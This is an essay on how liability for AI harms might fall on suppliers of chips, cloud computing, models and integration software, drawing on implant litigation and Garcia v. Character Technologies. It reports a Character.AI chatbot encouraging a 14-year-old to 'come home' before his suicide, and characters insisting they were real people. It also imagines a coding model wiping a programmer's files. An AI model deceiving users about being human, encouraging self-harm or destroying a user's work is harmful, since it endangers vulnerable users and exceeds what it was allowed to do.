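# What Suppliers of Chips, Models and Software Can Owe for the Behavior of AI Systems They Cannot See

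## Who supplies the parts of an AI system, and what each supplier can see

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually contains parts from several firms. One firm designs the chips, another rents out the computers that hold them, a third trains a general-purpose model, and a fourth writes the software that fits the model to a task. Each of these firms is a component supplier, meaning that it provides a part of the system but does not put the finished system to use. The organization that does, such as a hospital, a bank or an employer, is the deployer. When the system injures someone, the cause may be a part that the deployer bought but could not inspect, even though the deployer is the obvious place to look for an answer. The firm that supplied the part may not have known where it would be used.

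AI supply chains can be long and complicated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. The map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. Many of the firms hold several roles at once. For example, a company that rents out computing may also train models and distribute applications. "Supplier" therefore describes a firm's role in one AI system, and the same firm may be the deployer of another.

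### One chatbot, five firms

A hypothetical clinic uses a chatbot to sort patients. A patient types in symptoms, and the chatbot advises calling an ambulance, booking an appointment or resting at home.

The chipmaker knows how its processors perform and who ordered them, but it cannot tell from a chip's ordinary operation that a calculation concerns chest pain. After the sale, it can release new driver software or refuse the buyer's next order. The cloud provider, which rents out computing power and storage in its own data centers, knows the account holder, the bill and the pattern of use, and can suspend the account. The model developer knows the training data, the test results and many of the model's weaknesses. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also alter it, filter its replies or cut a customer off.

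The integrator builds a product around someone else's model. Here it writes the chatbot's standing instructions, decides which symptoms trigger a warning and connects the chatbot to the appointment system. It can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, but it usually cannot correct the underlying model, and it may learn of a new version only when the chatbot starts to answer differently. The clinic, as deployer, can switch the chatbot off. It knows its patients, hears their complaints and knows whether a nurse reads the advice before anyone acts on it.

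*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded legal analysis of British and EU regulation, describes the same mismatch. Developers know a model's limits but not its uses. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. Some risks stay hidden because suppliers keep what they know confidential or do not realize they have created them, and others appear only when the parts run together.

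Any rule about faulty parts is hard to apply when the risk comes from how the parts combine. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical case. A worker tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. Another firm's model then writes a therapeutic reply, and a moment of stress ends as a formal report, even though every part may have worked as its maker designed it.

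### Visibility by route of supply

A supplier's visibility is what it can learn about who uses its part, what they use it for, and what happens as a result. This depends heavily on how the part reaches the customer, though contracts and privacy settings can change what any of the suppliers below can see.

| Route of supply | What the supplier can ordinarily learn | What it can change after delivery |
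|---|---|---|
| Chip sold outright | The first buyer, the order and any warranty claims; little about later owners | Driver updates, support and future sales |
| Rented computing | The account holder, payments, and the amount and timing of use; contents only where contract and technology allow | Access to the computers |
| Model reached through its developer's own service | The account, the prompts and the replies, subject to privacy terms; rarely what the user did next | The model, its filters and the customer's access |
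| Same model resold by a cloud provider | Whatever the reseller's contract lets it pass on | New versions; individual customers' access mostly through the reseller |
| Model installed on a customer's closed network | The customer and the contract, then whatever the customer reports | Updates that the customer agrees to install |
| Open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer | Download counts and public reports | Later releases; existing copies stay as they are |

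A developer that runs its own service can see more than any other supplier, because every prompt passes through its servers. But it may not know a prompt's purpose, since a question about chest pain may come from a patient, a medical student or a novelist. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reported that AI services typically made few if any checks on customers' identities or intentions. When a cloud provider resells access to a model, the provider may be the firm able to notice misuse, while the developer remains the firm able to retrain the model.

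A developer that releases a model's weights openly lets deployers inspect the model but can no longer see how they deploy it. Neumann and Singh add that outsiders may still be unable to see how the software around an open model works.

System prompts are the standing instructions that a firm places ahead of a user's message. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain can see only the prompts it added itself. That describes the clinic well, but it is less accurate for a developer that hosts the model, because the integrator's instructions arrive on the developer's servers as text, whether or not anyone there reads them.

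### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along its own supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. The chipmaker in the clinic example would know the cloud provider and possibly the model developer, but the clinic is two steps further along the chain.

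Their paper is a conceptual analysis that draws on law, computing and political economy. It contains no measurements, so "one step, perhaps two" is an informed generalization. Reliable risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how it is used, and the paper's most important claim is that in many cases no single firm knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues see some promise in know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, and in monitoring for misuse, but they expect these to reveal only a step or two of the chain.

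The same paper also describes how providers keep a good deal of control over customers whose purposes they have not asked about. Providers write the service terms, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what happens through it. Under European data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a firm can be responsible for data processing it influences even if it never had access to the personal data.

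In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. They readily acknowledged harms but almost always said that someone else in the supply chain should deal with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who built machine-translation demonstrations, said the client who deploys the service is ultimately responsible. Participants felt they had more control the closer their work was to a particular use.

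A sample of 27 cannot show how common these views are, and the engineers' beliefs about their control may be wrong. In some of their own stories, firms acted against misuse without needing to see every use of their products. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face) into facial recognition (identifying whose face it is). Another participant's company canceled a contract with a customer whose unethical use of its software had made the news.

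Later research has mostly refined the idea of a horizon without measuring it. Neumann and Singh stress that control is divided among firms, as visibility is, since each firm can generally change only the components it manages. They also doubt that the components remain separable once they interact. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, likewise argue that AI supply chains are not modular. If they are right, investigators will sometimes be unable to trace a bad answer to one supplier's component, even with every record.

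### Upstream suppliers in the incident records

Public records of AI failures offer a rough test of how far outsiders can trace a harm back up the supply chain. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. They mainly wanted to learn whether companies had disclosed such risks to investors, but they also looked for upstream providers. A large language model read each incident's record and the linked news articles. It first identified the component that failed, or through which the harm acted, and then marked that component's supplier as named, described without a name, or unknown.

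The study does not report how often the model could identify an upstream supplier, and its main count leaves these firms out. In a side calculation, including them added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, mostly through Alphabet (11), Meta (10), Amazon (7) and Nvidia (6). The researchers could not test another 23 links because they lacked the necessary filings. The 53 incidents understate how often suppliers appear in the records, because the calculation covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, not private developers such as OpenAI, and omits incidents that were already in the sample through another firm.

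Still, incident records often do not identify who supplied the system. In 2018 a machine at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, and the records do not include the machine's manufacturer. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious actors or misuse, 1,706 list no organization that provided or deployed the system. People who cannot identify a supplier will struggle to sue it, even if their claim is strong.

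### What a supplier might owe

A supplier could owe several things that require very different amounts of visibility. It might owe a sound part, such as a chip that computes correctly or a model that does not invent drug doses. To supply one, it needs to know its own product and the uses it invites, but not the individual clinic using it. It might owe information, such as test results showing that the model misses symptoms when patients describe them in Spanish. It might owe checks on customers, which require the supplier to know more, since it must find out before delivery who is buying and perhaps why. After delivery, it might owe action on warning signs. If the clinic reports that the chatbot told a stroke patient to rest at home, the developer needs a way to receive the report and some power to respond. It might also owe payment for harm, which a firm can make without ever having heard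 of the clinic, provided the law makes it liable.

A claim for payment commonly rests on negligence or strict liability. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the supplier owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. What is reasonable depends on what the supplier could foresee and what a precaution would have cost. For example, skipping a $1,000 test looks careless if the test would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 injury, which is an expected loss of $5,000. If no reasonable developer could have anticipated the danger, the negligence claim generally fails. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That would protect suppliers from liability for many first accidents, but it would help them much less after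 30 complaints about the same fault.

Strict liability makes a supplier liable for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The patient still has to prove the defect and its link to the injury. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper notes that the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors has already prompted arguments for strict liability. In the United States, however, the component parts doctrine largely limits a component maker's liability to defects in its own part and to integration work in which it substantially participated.

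### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another approach places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose the model behind the chatbot tends to play down chest pain in women. The developer can correct this for $50,000. Otherwise, each of the 400 clinics that use the model must spend $1,000 on its own safeguard, or $400,000 in total. If both remedies work equally well, the developer's fix saves $350,000, and it is cheaper whenever more than 50 clinics need protection. Yet no single clinic would pay for that fix, since its own safeguard costs a fiftieth as much. The developer also has little reason to pay, unless the law, a contract or the fear of losing customers gives it one.

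The calculation depends on how the clinics get the model. If they run downloaded copies of an open-weight model, each must install the corrected version. At $200 a clinic, that brings the cost of the upstream fix to $130,000, and the fix protects only the patients of clinics that install it. A crude fix can also cost more than it saves. If the developer blocks all discussion of chest pain, and this costs 10,000 other customers $50 each, that adds $500,000 to the cost and makes the clinics' own safeguards better value. Some precautions, such as putting a nurse on the night shift, can be taken only by the clinics.

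The developer also has to hear about the fault. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) argues that deployers need a way to pass problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. Without one, 400 clinics can each discover the same error while the developer keeps supplying the faulty product.

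## Implant materials and the rule that a supplier answers for its own part

American courts worked out much of the law on component suppliers in lawsuits over medical implants. Two of the manufacturers, Vitek and Dow Corning, went bankrupt, and implant patients sued the larger companies behind them. DuPont had made the Teflon in Vitek's jaw implants. General Electric (GE) had sold silicone to several makers of breast implants. Dow Chemical, by contrast, owned half of Dow Corning and had tested silicones for it. Most of the claims failed, for reasons an AI supplier could now use in its own defense.

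### Teflon in the jaw

In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented a spongy implant material called Proplast and founded Vitek to sell it. Vitek's jaw implant had a layer of Teflon film where it rubbed against the jawbone. The implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials.

*In re Temporomandibular Joint Implants* (1996), a federal appeals ruling from the Eighth Circuit covering about 280 lawsuits, recounts that DuPont wrote to the hospital in March 1967. DuPont said that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the long-term studies that such use required. It also mentioned published reports that pure Teflon implants tended to break up in load-bearing joints. Homsy replied that he knew the studies and that later work had solved the problem. The hospital signed a disclaimer, and DuPont filled its orders.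 The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the implant in 1983, but by the late 1980s it was clear that the film was wearing into particles. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in 1989 because of the lawsuits, and in 1991 the FDA ordered the implants off the market.

The patients argued that the film's design was defective for a use DuPont could foresee, and that DuPont should have warned them or their doctors. The Eighth Circuit rejected both claims. The film worked well in pipe insulation and solar collectors, and Vitek had chosen the wrong material. If DuPont had designed the film differently, it would have been a different material. It did not matter whether DuPont could foresee the danger, because a duty based on foresight would require suppliers to retain an expert in every customer's line of business.

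One of the three judges dissented, writing that there was evidence that DuPont knew where the film would be used and that it could disintegrate in a load-bearing joint whatever the implant's design. The majority never fully answered him. The cost of investigating every customer's product is a good reason not to make suppliers search for dangers, but a much weaker reason to excuse a supplier that already knows of one. DuPont's best answer is that it had passed on what it knew to a buyer who insisted that he knew better.

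### Silicone by the drum, and a parent company's laboratory

GE worked more closely with its customers. It developed some silicone compounds to an implant maker's requirements, recommended mixing ratios and once helped a customer remove ripples from its implant shells. The judge handling the consolidated breast implant cases in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama at first thought that a jury in some states could find GE liable, but he reversed himself in *In re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1997). He reasoned that the buyers were experienced manufacturers who mixed and baked the silicone into something quite different, and that companies such as Goodyear and IBM used the same compounds safely in other products.

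GE had some information about silicone's biological effects that the implant makers lacked. The judge did not think this information would have changed the implants, but that was a guess about what other companies would have done, and no jury considered it.

Dow Chemical had not supplied the materials at issue, so the patients relied mainly on a theory called negligent undertaking. Under this theory, a firm that takes on a task for someone else must perform it with reasonable care if it should recognize that other people's safety depends on the task. In a separate 1997 ruling on silicone jaw implants, *In re Temporomandibular Joint Implants*, the Eighth Circuit counted about a dozen limited toxicology tests over some three decades, none of which examined whether a compound was safe to implant. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court likewise found that Dow Chemical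 owed no duty to breast implant patients.

The Nevada Supreme Court disagreed in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum* (1998). Charlotte Mahlum had fallen ill, and one of her Dow Corning implants had ruptured. A Reno jury awarded her and her husband about $14.1 million. *US woman wins compensation in breast implant case* (Rutter, 1995) reports that Dow Chemical faced 13,000 such cases at the time. The Supreme Court reversed the fraud verdicts and struck out $10 million in punitive damages, but it upheld the negligence verdict, worth roughly $4.15 million. The evidence in Nevada was stronger. Dow Corning had sent every silicone compound it made from the 1940s to the 1970s to Dow Chemical for testing. In 1970 Dow Chemical found that the fluid later used in Mahlum's type of implant had migrated to test animals' major organs, and neither company told the medical community.

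EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases* reports that numerous later studies found no significant link between the implants and the diseases that plaintiffs described. But the court's legal reasoning does not depend on whether the implants caused disease. A firm can owe a duty to strangers because of safety tests it ran for another company, even if it never sold that company's product.

### Section 5 of the Restatement

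The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that summarize American case law. They bind a court only if the court adopts them. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, approved in 1997, sets out the component parts doctrine. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries* (2001), after finding that every court that had considered the issue had accepted it.

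The section applies to a business that sells or distributes a component, when a product containing that component injures someone or damages property. The injured person can win in either of two ways:

- **The component was bad.** The plaintiff proves that the component was itself defective and that this defect caused the harm. The defect may lie in one badly made unit, in the whole design or in a missing warning.
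- **The component was sound, but its supplier helped to build it in.** Here the plaintiff must prove that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that the product's defect caused the harm.

*Davis* shows how a sound part can end up in a dangerous machine. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses. Each had a light beam, and the line stopped if anything broke the beam. The factory's layout put an unloading robot inside the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

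Davis's own expert criticized the line, not the press as a stand-alone machine. The remaining question was whether Komatsu had helped design the line, which another firm had drawn up to the factory owner's specifications. The Tennessee court explained the rule and left the federal courts to apply it. A federal trial judge had already ruled for Komatsu.

According to the official comments, a supplier may meet the test of "substantial participation" if it accepts an invitation to design a component that will perform specifically as part of the product, helps to modify the product so that the component fits, or plays a substantial role in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough.

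In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a chemical company recommends a resin for water heaters, explaining that it withstood 212 degrees Fahrenheit in tests on pieces at least a quarter of an inch thick. The heater company makes its walls half that thick, one fails, and the chemical company is not liable. A harder question is whether a supplier designed a part for a particular product or only to the buyer's specifications. GE won partly because the judge found that its custom compounds were designed to the buyer's specifications.

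The main reason for the rule is that, without it, a supplier would need enough expertise to scrutinize products it had no part in developing and second-guess the company already responsible for them. The rule makes sense as long as that company can pay. Vitek could not, so the jaw implant patients could not collect damages from the only defendant the court considered responsible.

### Bulk suppliers and expert buyers

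Two older rules support the same result. Under the bulk supplier rule, a company that ships material by the drum or tank car may generally rely on the manufacturer to warn the eventual users, because a label on a drum will not reach a patient. Under the sophisticated buyer rule, a supplier need not warn an expert buyer of dangers that the buyer understands or is better placed to judge. The Alabama judge saw the two rules as overlapping and considered the defense strongest when a knowledgeable manufacturer transforms a generally safe bulk material and the supplier has little or no role in designing the product.

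This protection does not cover the supplier of a defective batch. Fischer (2002) observes that suppliers of raw materials are seldom liable, but he cites an older Restatement's example in which a supplier would be liable for coffee beans contaminated with arsenic.

California has also limited how far a supplier can rely on its buyer to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a broker had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer that used it in pipes. William Webb handled the pipes and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The California Supreme Court held that the component parts doctrine did not protect the seller of a material that was dangerous in itself. Johns-Manville's expertise alone did not excuse the broker either. A supplier had to warn the buyer, or know that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger, and it had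 to actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others. The court let the jury's verdict against the broker stand. California's civil jury instructions (CACI) now quote *Webb* on the component parts doctrine.

### Warnings about other companies' parts

In a related group of cases, a supplier's own product is safe until someone adds another part. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a Navy veteran sued companies that had sold pumps and valves for warships. Other firms had made the asbestos insulation and replacement gaskets he was exposed to. The California Supreme Court ruled for the pump and valve makers, holding that foreseeing that a customer will add a dangerous part does not by itself create liability. The defendant's own product must have contributed substantially to the harm, or the defendant must have participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

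The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of very similar equipment in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). It held that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires the added part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. The three dissenters would have left the duty with the makers of the asbestos parts. *DeVries* governs only maritime cases, so a claim on land still depends on state law.

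In *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016), the alleged injury came before there was a finished product. Flavio Ramos, a foundry worker, blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from metals, plaster and minerals that the defendants had supplied to his employer. The California Supreme Court allowed his claims to go ahead because the materials had allegedly hurt him while he was using them as intended. A similar case in AI might involve a coding model that wipes a programmer's files while she is still building a product with it.

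### Why Congress protected implant suppliers

DuPont and Dow Chemical had "consistent success" in the jaw implant suits, as Judge Bowman of the Eighth Circuit put it, but defending those suits was expensive. Suppose a supplier earns one cent per implant and sells enough material for 100,000 implants. Its $1,000 profit would pay a lawyer for only a few hours, so leaving the market makes sense even if the supplier expects to win every case. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker complained that plaintiffs used a "shotgun approach" that drew in innocent suppliers and kept them in litigation for two or three years. Congress feared that makers of pacemakers, heart valves and other implants would run out of materials.

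The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that supply raw materials or component parts for medical implants from liability for harm the implants cause. A supplier remains liable if it also acted as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or if its material failed to meet the specifications in its contract. Suppliers can ask for dismissal early, and the exchange of evidence with them generally stops until the judge decides. After a trial, a court can sometimes bring a supplier back into the case if the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. The Act does not protect suppliers of the silicone gel and envelopes used in breast implants.

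A chipmaker whose processor goes into a pacemaker could qualify for this protection, but not one whose processor runs a clinic's chatbot. The argument for the Act would also be weaker coming from a model developer. DuPont could give up a customer that bought a few cents' worth of film per implant. A company that mainly sells access to models can hardly abandon everyone who builds on them, though it might well stop serving hospitals.

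### Applying the rule to a model and a chip

Lawyers have started to test the doctrine on AI, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* a federal judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) draws on cases about components and raw materials to identify five factors courts should consider: the relative expertise of the firms, the stage at which a precaution is most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether the supplier should foresee specific uses and risks, and how far each firm participated in the harmful outcome.

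The table applies these factors to the clinic's triage chatbot. The fine-tuned model is one the developer has trained further on the clinic's past cases.

| Factor | General-purpose model | Model fine-tuned by its developer for the clinic | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Developer knows the model; integrator and clinic know triage | Developer has also studied the clinic's cases | Chipmaker knows computing |
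| Most efficient stage | Training, for general faults; the integrator's instructions, for triage rules | Fine-tuning and the tests before delivery | After the chip, except for calculation errors |
| Context | Thousands of different uses | One use, with lives at stake | Almost any computation |
| Foreseeable risk | Bad medical advice in general | Missed emergencies at this clinic | Wrong calculations |
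| Participation | Supplies the model and its documentation | Shapes the advice that patients receive | None in the chatbot |

The chip is the easiest case. In 1996 the Eighth Circuit relied on an earlier decision about a woman who caught her hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning chitterlings. The company that supplied the chain was not liable, because the chain was sound and the company had no role in designing the machine. The maker of a chip that calculates correctly is in much the same position. If the chip calculates incorrectly and the error changes the chatbot's advice, the chipmaker could be liable under the first part of section 5.

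By contrast, a developer that fine-tunes a model on one clinic's records and tests it on that clinic's emergencies is designing a component to perform specifically as part of the product. GE's defense would be hard to repeat, since no other company is using the same model safely for something else, as Goodyear and IBM did with GE's material. The answer could change if the clinic did the fine-tuning itself with a tool that the developer offers to everyone, because the developer's help would then look more like technical advice.

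The general-purpose model is a harder case because the argument that protected DuPont from liability does not fit it well. A redesigned Teflon would be a different material, but a developer can correct a model's tendency to play down chest pain in women and still sell it as the same general-purpose model. A plaintiff could therefore call the tendency a defect in the component, especially if it also appears in ordinary conversations outside the clinic. The developer would answer that it sold a model for many purposes and warned against relying on it for triage, and that the integrator chose to ignore the warning. The strength of that defense depends partly on whether the developer was promoting the model to hospitals at the time.

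Foreseeability would matter more under Botero Arcila's approach than it did in the implant cases, where the Eighth Circuit called it irrelevant. Her use of foreseeability fits *DeVries* better. A developer that tells clinics to connect its model to a medical database it knows is full of errors resembles an equipment maker whose pump requires an asbestos gasket. A developer that only knows some customers will connect databases has a better defense.

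### When the part cannot be separated from the whole

The rule that a supplier answers for its own part assumes that a court can tell the component from the finished product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that courts often can't do this with general-purpose models. Once another firm has fine-tuned a model or built it into an application, they write, nobody can cleanly divide the result into its original components. Courts would have to trace each modification and connect it to the harm, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, similarly argues that fine-tuning restructures a model's behavior and risks, and that the law is wrong to treat it as ordinary use.

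Engineers can sometimes separate the causes by experiment, which was never possible with a ruptured implant. Suppose a specialist firm fine-tunes the clinic's model and the integrator then adds an instruction to avoid unnecessary ambulance calls. Investigators replay 100 chest pain cases that needed an ambulance. The original model recommends an ambulance in 96 of them and the fine-tuned model in 95. With the instruction added, the fine-tuned model recommends an ambulance in only 70. If the original model with the same instruction does so in 71, the instruction clearly caused the drop.

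But suppose the original model with the instruction scores 94. Neither change does much damage alone, and together they account for the loss of 26 ambulances. Further testing cannot show the court how many of the 26 are due to the specialist firm and how many to the integrator. This is the clearest case of the inseparability objection, which Hopkins and colleagues' doubts about modular supply chains also support.

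The best reply is that section 5 does not require a court to divide the 26. GE's silicone also changed chemically in a way nobody could reverse, and the judge counted this in GE's favor. He looked at who had chosen the materials, designed the implant and controlled its testing. In the chatbot's case, the integrator chose the combination and could have tested it before release. The specialist firm would share liability if it had helped to design the combination, and the original developer would be liable if its model was defective to begin with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes that whoever controls a layer of the system should be liable when that layer fails. A document naming the clinic as the system's owner would not make the clinic responsible for a model it cannot change.

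Control is easier to establish than causation, but it can be shared too. For example, a developer that hosts the model may have changed it the week before the accident. Wang and colleagues oppose exempting upstream developers because these developers are few and keep control over core parts of the system. The objection does show that the injured patient should not bear the cost of sorting out the evidence.

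One remedy is to shift that burden. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste sites, so that each contributor would be liable for its share unless it proved otherwise. A developer would be less liable if a customer had removed its safeguards. In a report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila also recommends easing the burden of proof, under a system where firms along the chain share liability if they were at fault.

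Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rely mainly on negligence, which he considers more flexible than product liability. If a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, or does something close to a crime, he would let the case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. He also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The implant cases partly support this warning. Dow Chemical lost in Nevada because of tests it had run, and the dissent in DuPont's case rested on studies the company had read. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that lets the government or neutral experts check that developers investigate the risks properly.

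## Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google as a component maker

In May 2025 a judge in Florida had to decide whether the component parts doctrine could apply to a chatbot. The case concerned Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and Sewell mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. He grew withdrawn, quit the school basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he came home right then. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he took his own life.

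In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On May 21, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims go ahead.

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly make the defendant liable. Conway therefore made no findings about how Sewell died or what Google had done, and her account of both comes from Garcia's complaint.

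### From LaMDA to Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a large language model trained on human dialogue and stories, as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. According to the complaint, Google still encouraged them to stay and continue the work. They began planning their own company while still employed there and left in November 2021. About a year later they launched Character.AI.

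In May 2023, Google agreed to provide Character Technologies with cloud computing and specialized chips in exchange for a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that they left "a shell of a company" behind.

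The license and the rehiring came about five months after Sewell's death, so they cannot have contributed to it, though they are evidence of how close the two companies were. To hold Google responsible for the death, Garcia had to rely on what Google did earlier.

### Google's part in the app

Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary technology and that it had not taken part in integrating any. Florida courts follow section 5 of the Restatement, so Garcia could rely on either a defective component or Google's substantial participation in integrating a component into the app.

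Conway accepted Google's argument in part, agreeing that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug manufacturer copied a brand-name drug's label. The brand-name companies had not thereby supplied a part of the generic product. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway found these allegations sufficient to make Google plausibly a component supplier.

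Conway relied on the cloud deal when she considered substantial participation. Garcia said Google's computing was necessary to build and maintain the app, and that without Google's chips it "wouldn't be a product." Conway considered this much deeper involvement than that of a car seat maker in an earlier Florida case, which had designed its seats with the carmaker but still had not substantially participated in integrating them.

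Garcia alleged that the model was defective because it made the characters seem human. They stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that this led Sewell to take their words too seriously, the danger Google's own employees had described.

The finding on participation is the weakest part of the ruling. A factory cannot run without electricity, but the power company does not help design what the factory makes. The seat maker arguably did more design work than a cloud provider does. The dates are also a problem for the finding, since Sewell was already using Character.AI the month before the cloud partnership began. Garcia's better argument was that the app's model began at Google. To prove it, she would have needed to show what the founders took with them when they left and how much of it remained in the model Sewell used.

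### What Google knew and how it helped

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. This claim does not depend on whether Google supplied a component, but it requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness about warning signs. A bank that overlooks odd transactions in a swindler's account, for example, has not aided and abetted the fraud.

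To decide whether Google plausibly knew, Conway looked to a case about a Wells Fargo customer who ran a Ponzi scheme. The bank's own fraud investigator had examined the customer's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity, and an appeals court held that the bank could have known about the scheme. Garcia pointed to Google's internal reports on LaMDA's defects and to its employees' research on the dangers of such models. Conway wrote that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

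Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, because strict liability does not depend on knowledge. Conway disagreed. The manufacturer may be liable without knowing about a defect, but a plaintiff can still prove that the company helping it knew.

The remaining question was whether the help was substantial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court had ruled for social media companies that served ISIS as they served everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. She also noted the amount and duration of the help and the close relationship between the companies.

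Her inference about knowledge is open to doubt. Wells Fargo's investigator had looked at the swindler's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had studied an earlier model that belonged to Google. The law professor Eric Goldman observed in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that evidence might show Google or Character Technologies had dealt with the problem after 2021. Google's alleged knowledge came from having built LaMDA, not from its role as a cloud provider, so Google would have had it even if it could not read conversations on the app.

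The founders had also worked on LaMDA and were at Google when its employees raised their concerns, so Google could argue under the sophisticated buyer rule that they needed no warning. But this history could also hurt Google, because the aiding-and-abetting claim is stronger if both companies knew that the product was dangerous and Google went on helping.

### When an app is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's highest court has adopted an older section of the Restatement that gives examples of products, such as cars and water heaters, but no definition. The newer Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar to those of tangible property.

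American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected product liability claims about a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and about the Dungeons & Dragons game books. But in 2022 a Florida trial court ruled that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, said the app had distracted the driver, so the claim concerned how the app worked and not any ideas it expressed.

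Conway followed the same approach. Garcia complained about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters behave like people. These were design choices, and Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from them. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

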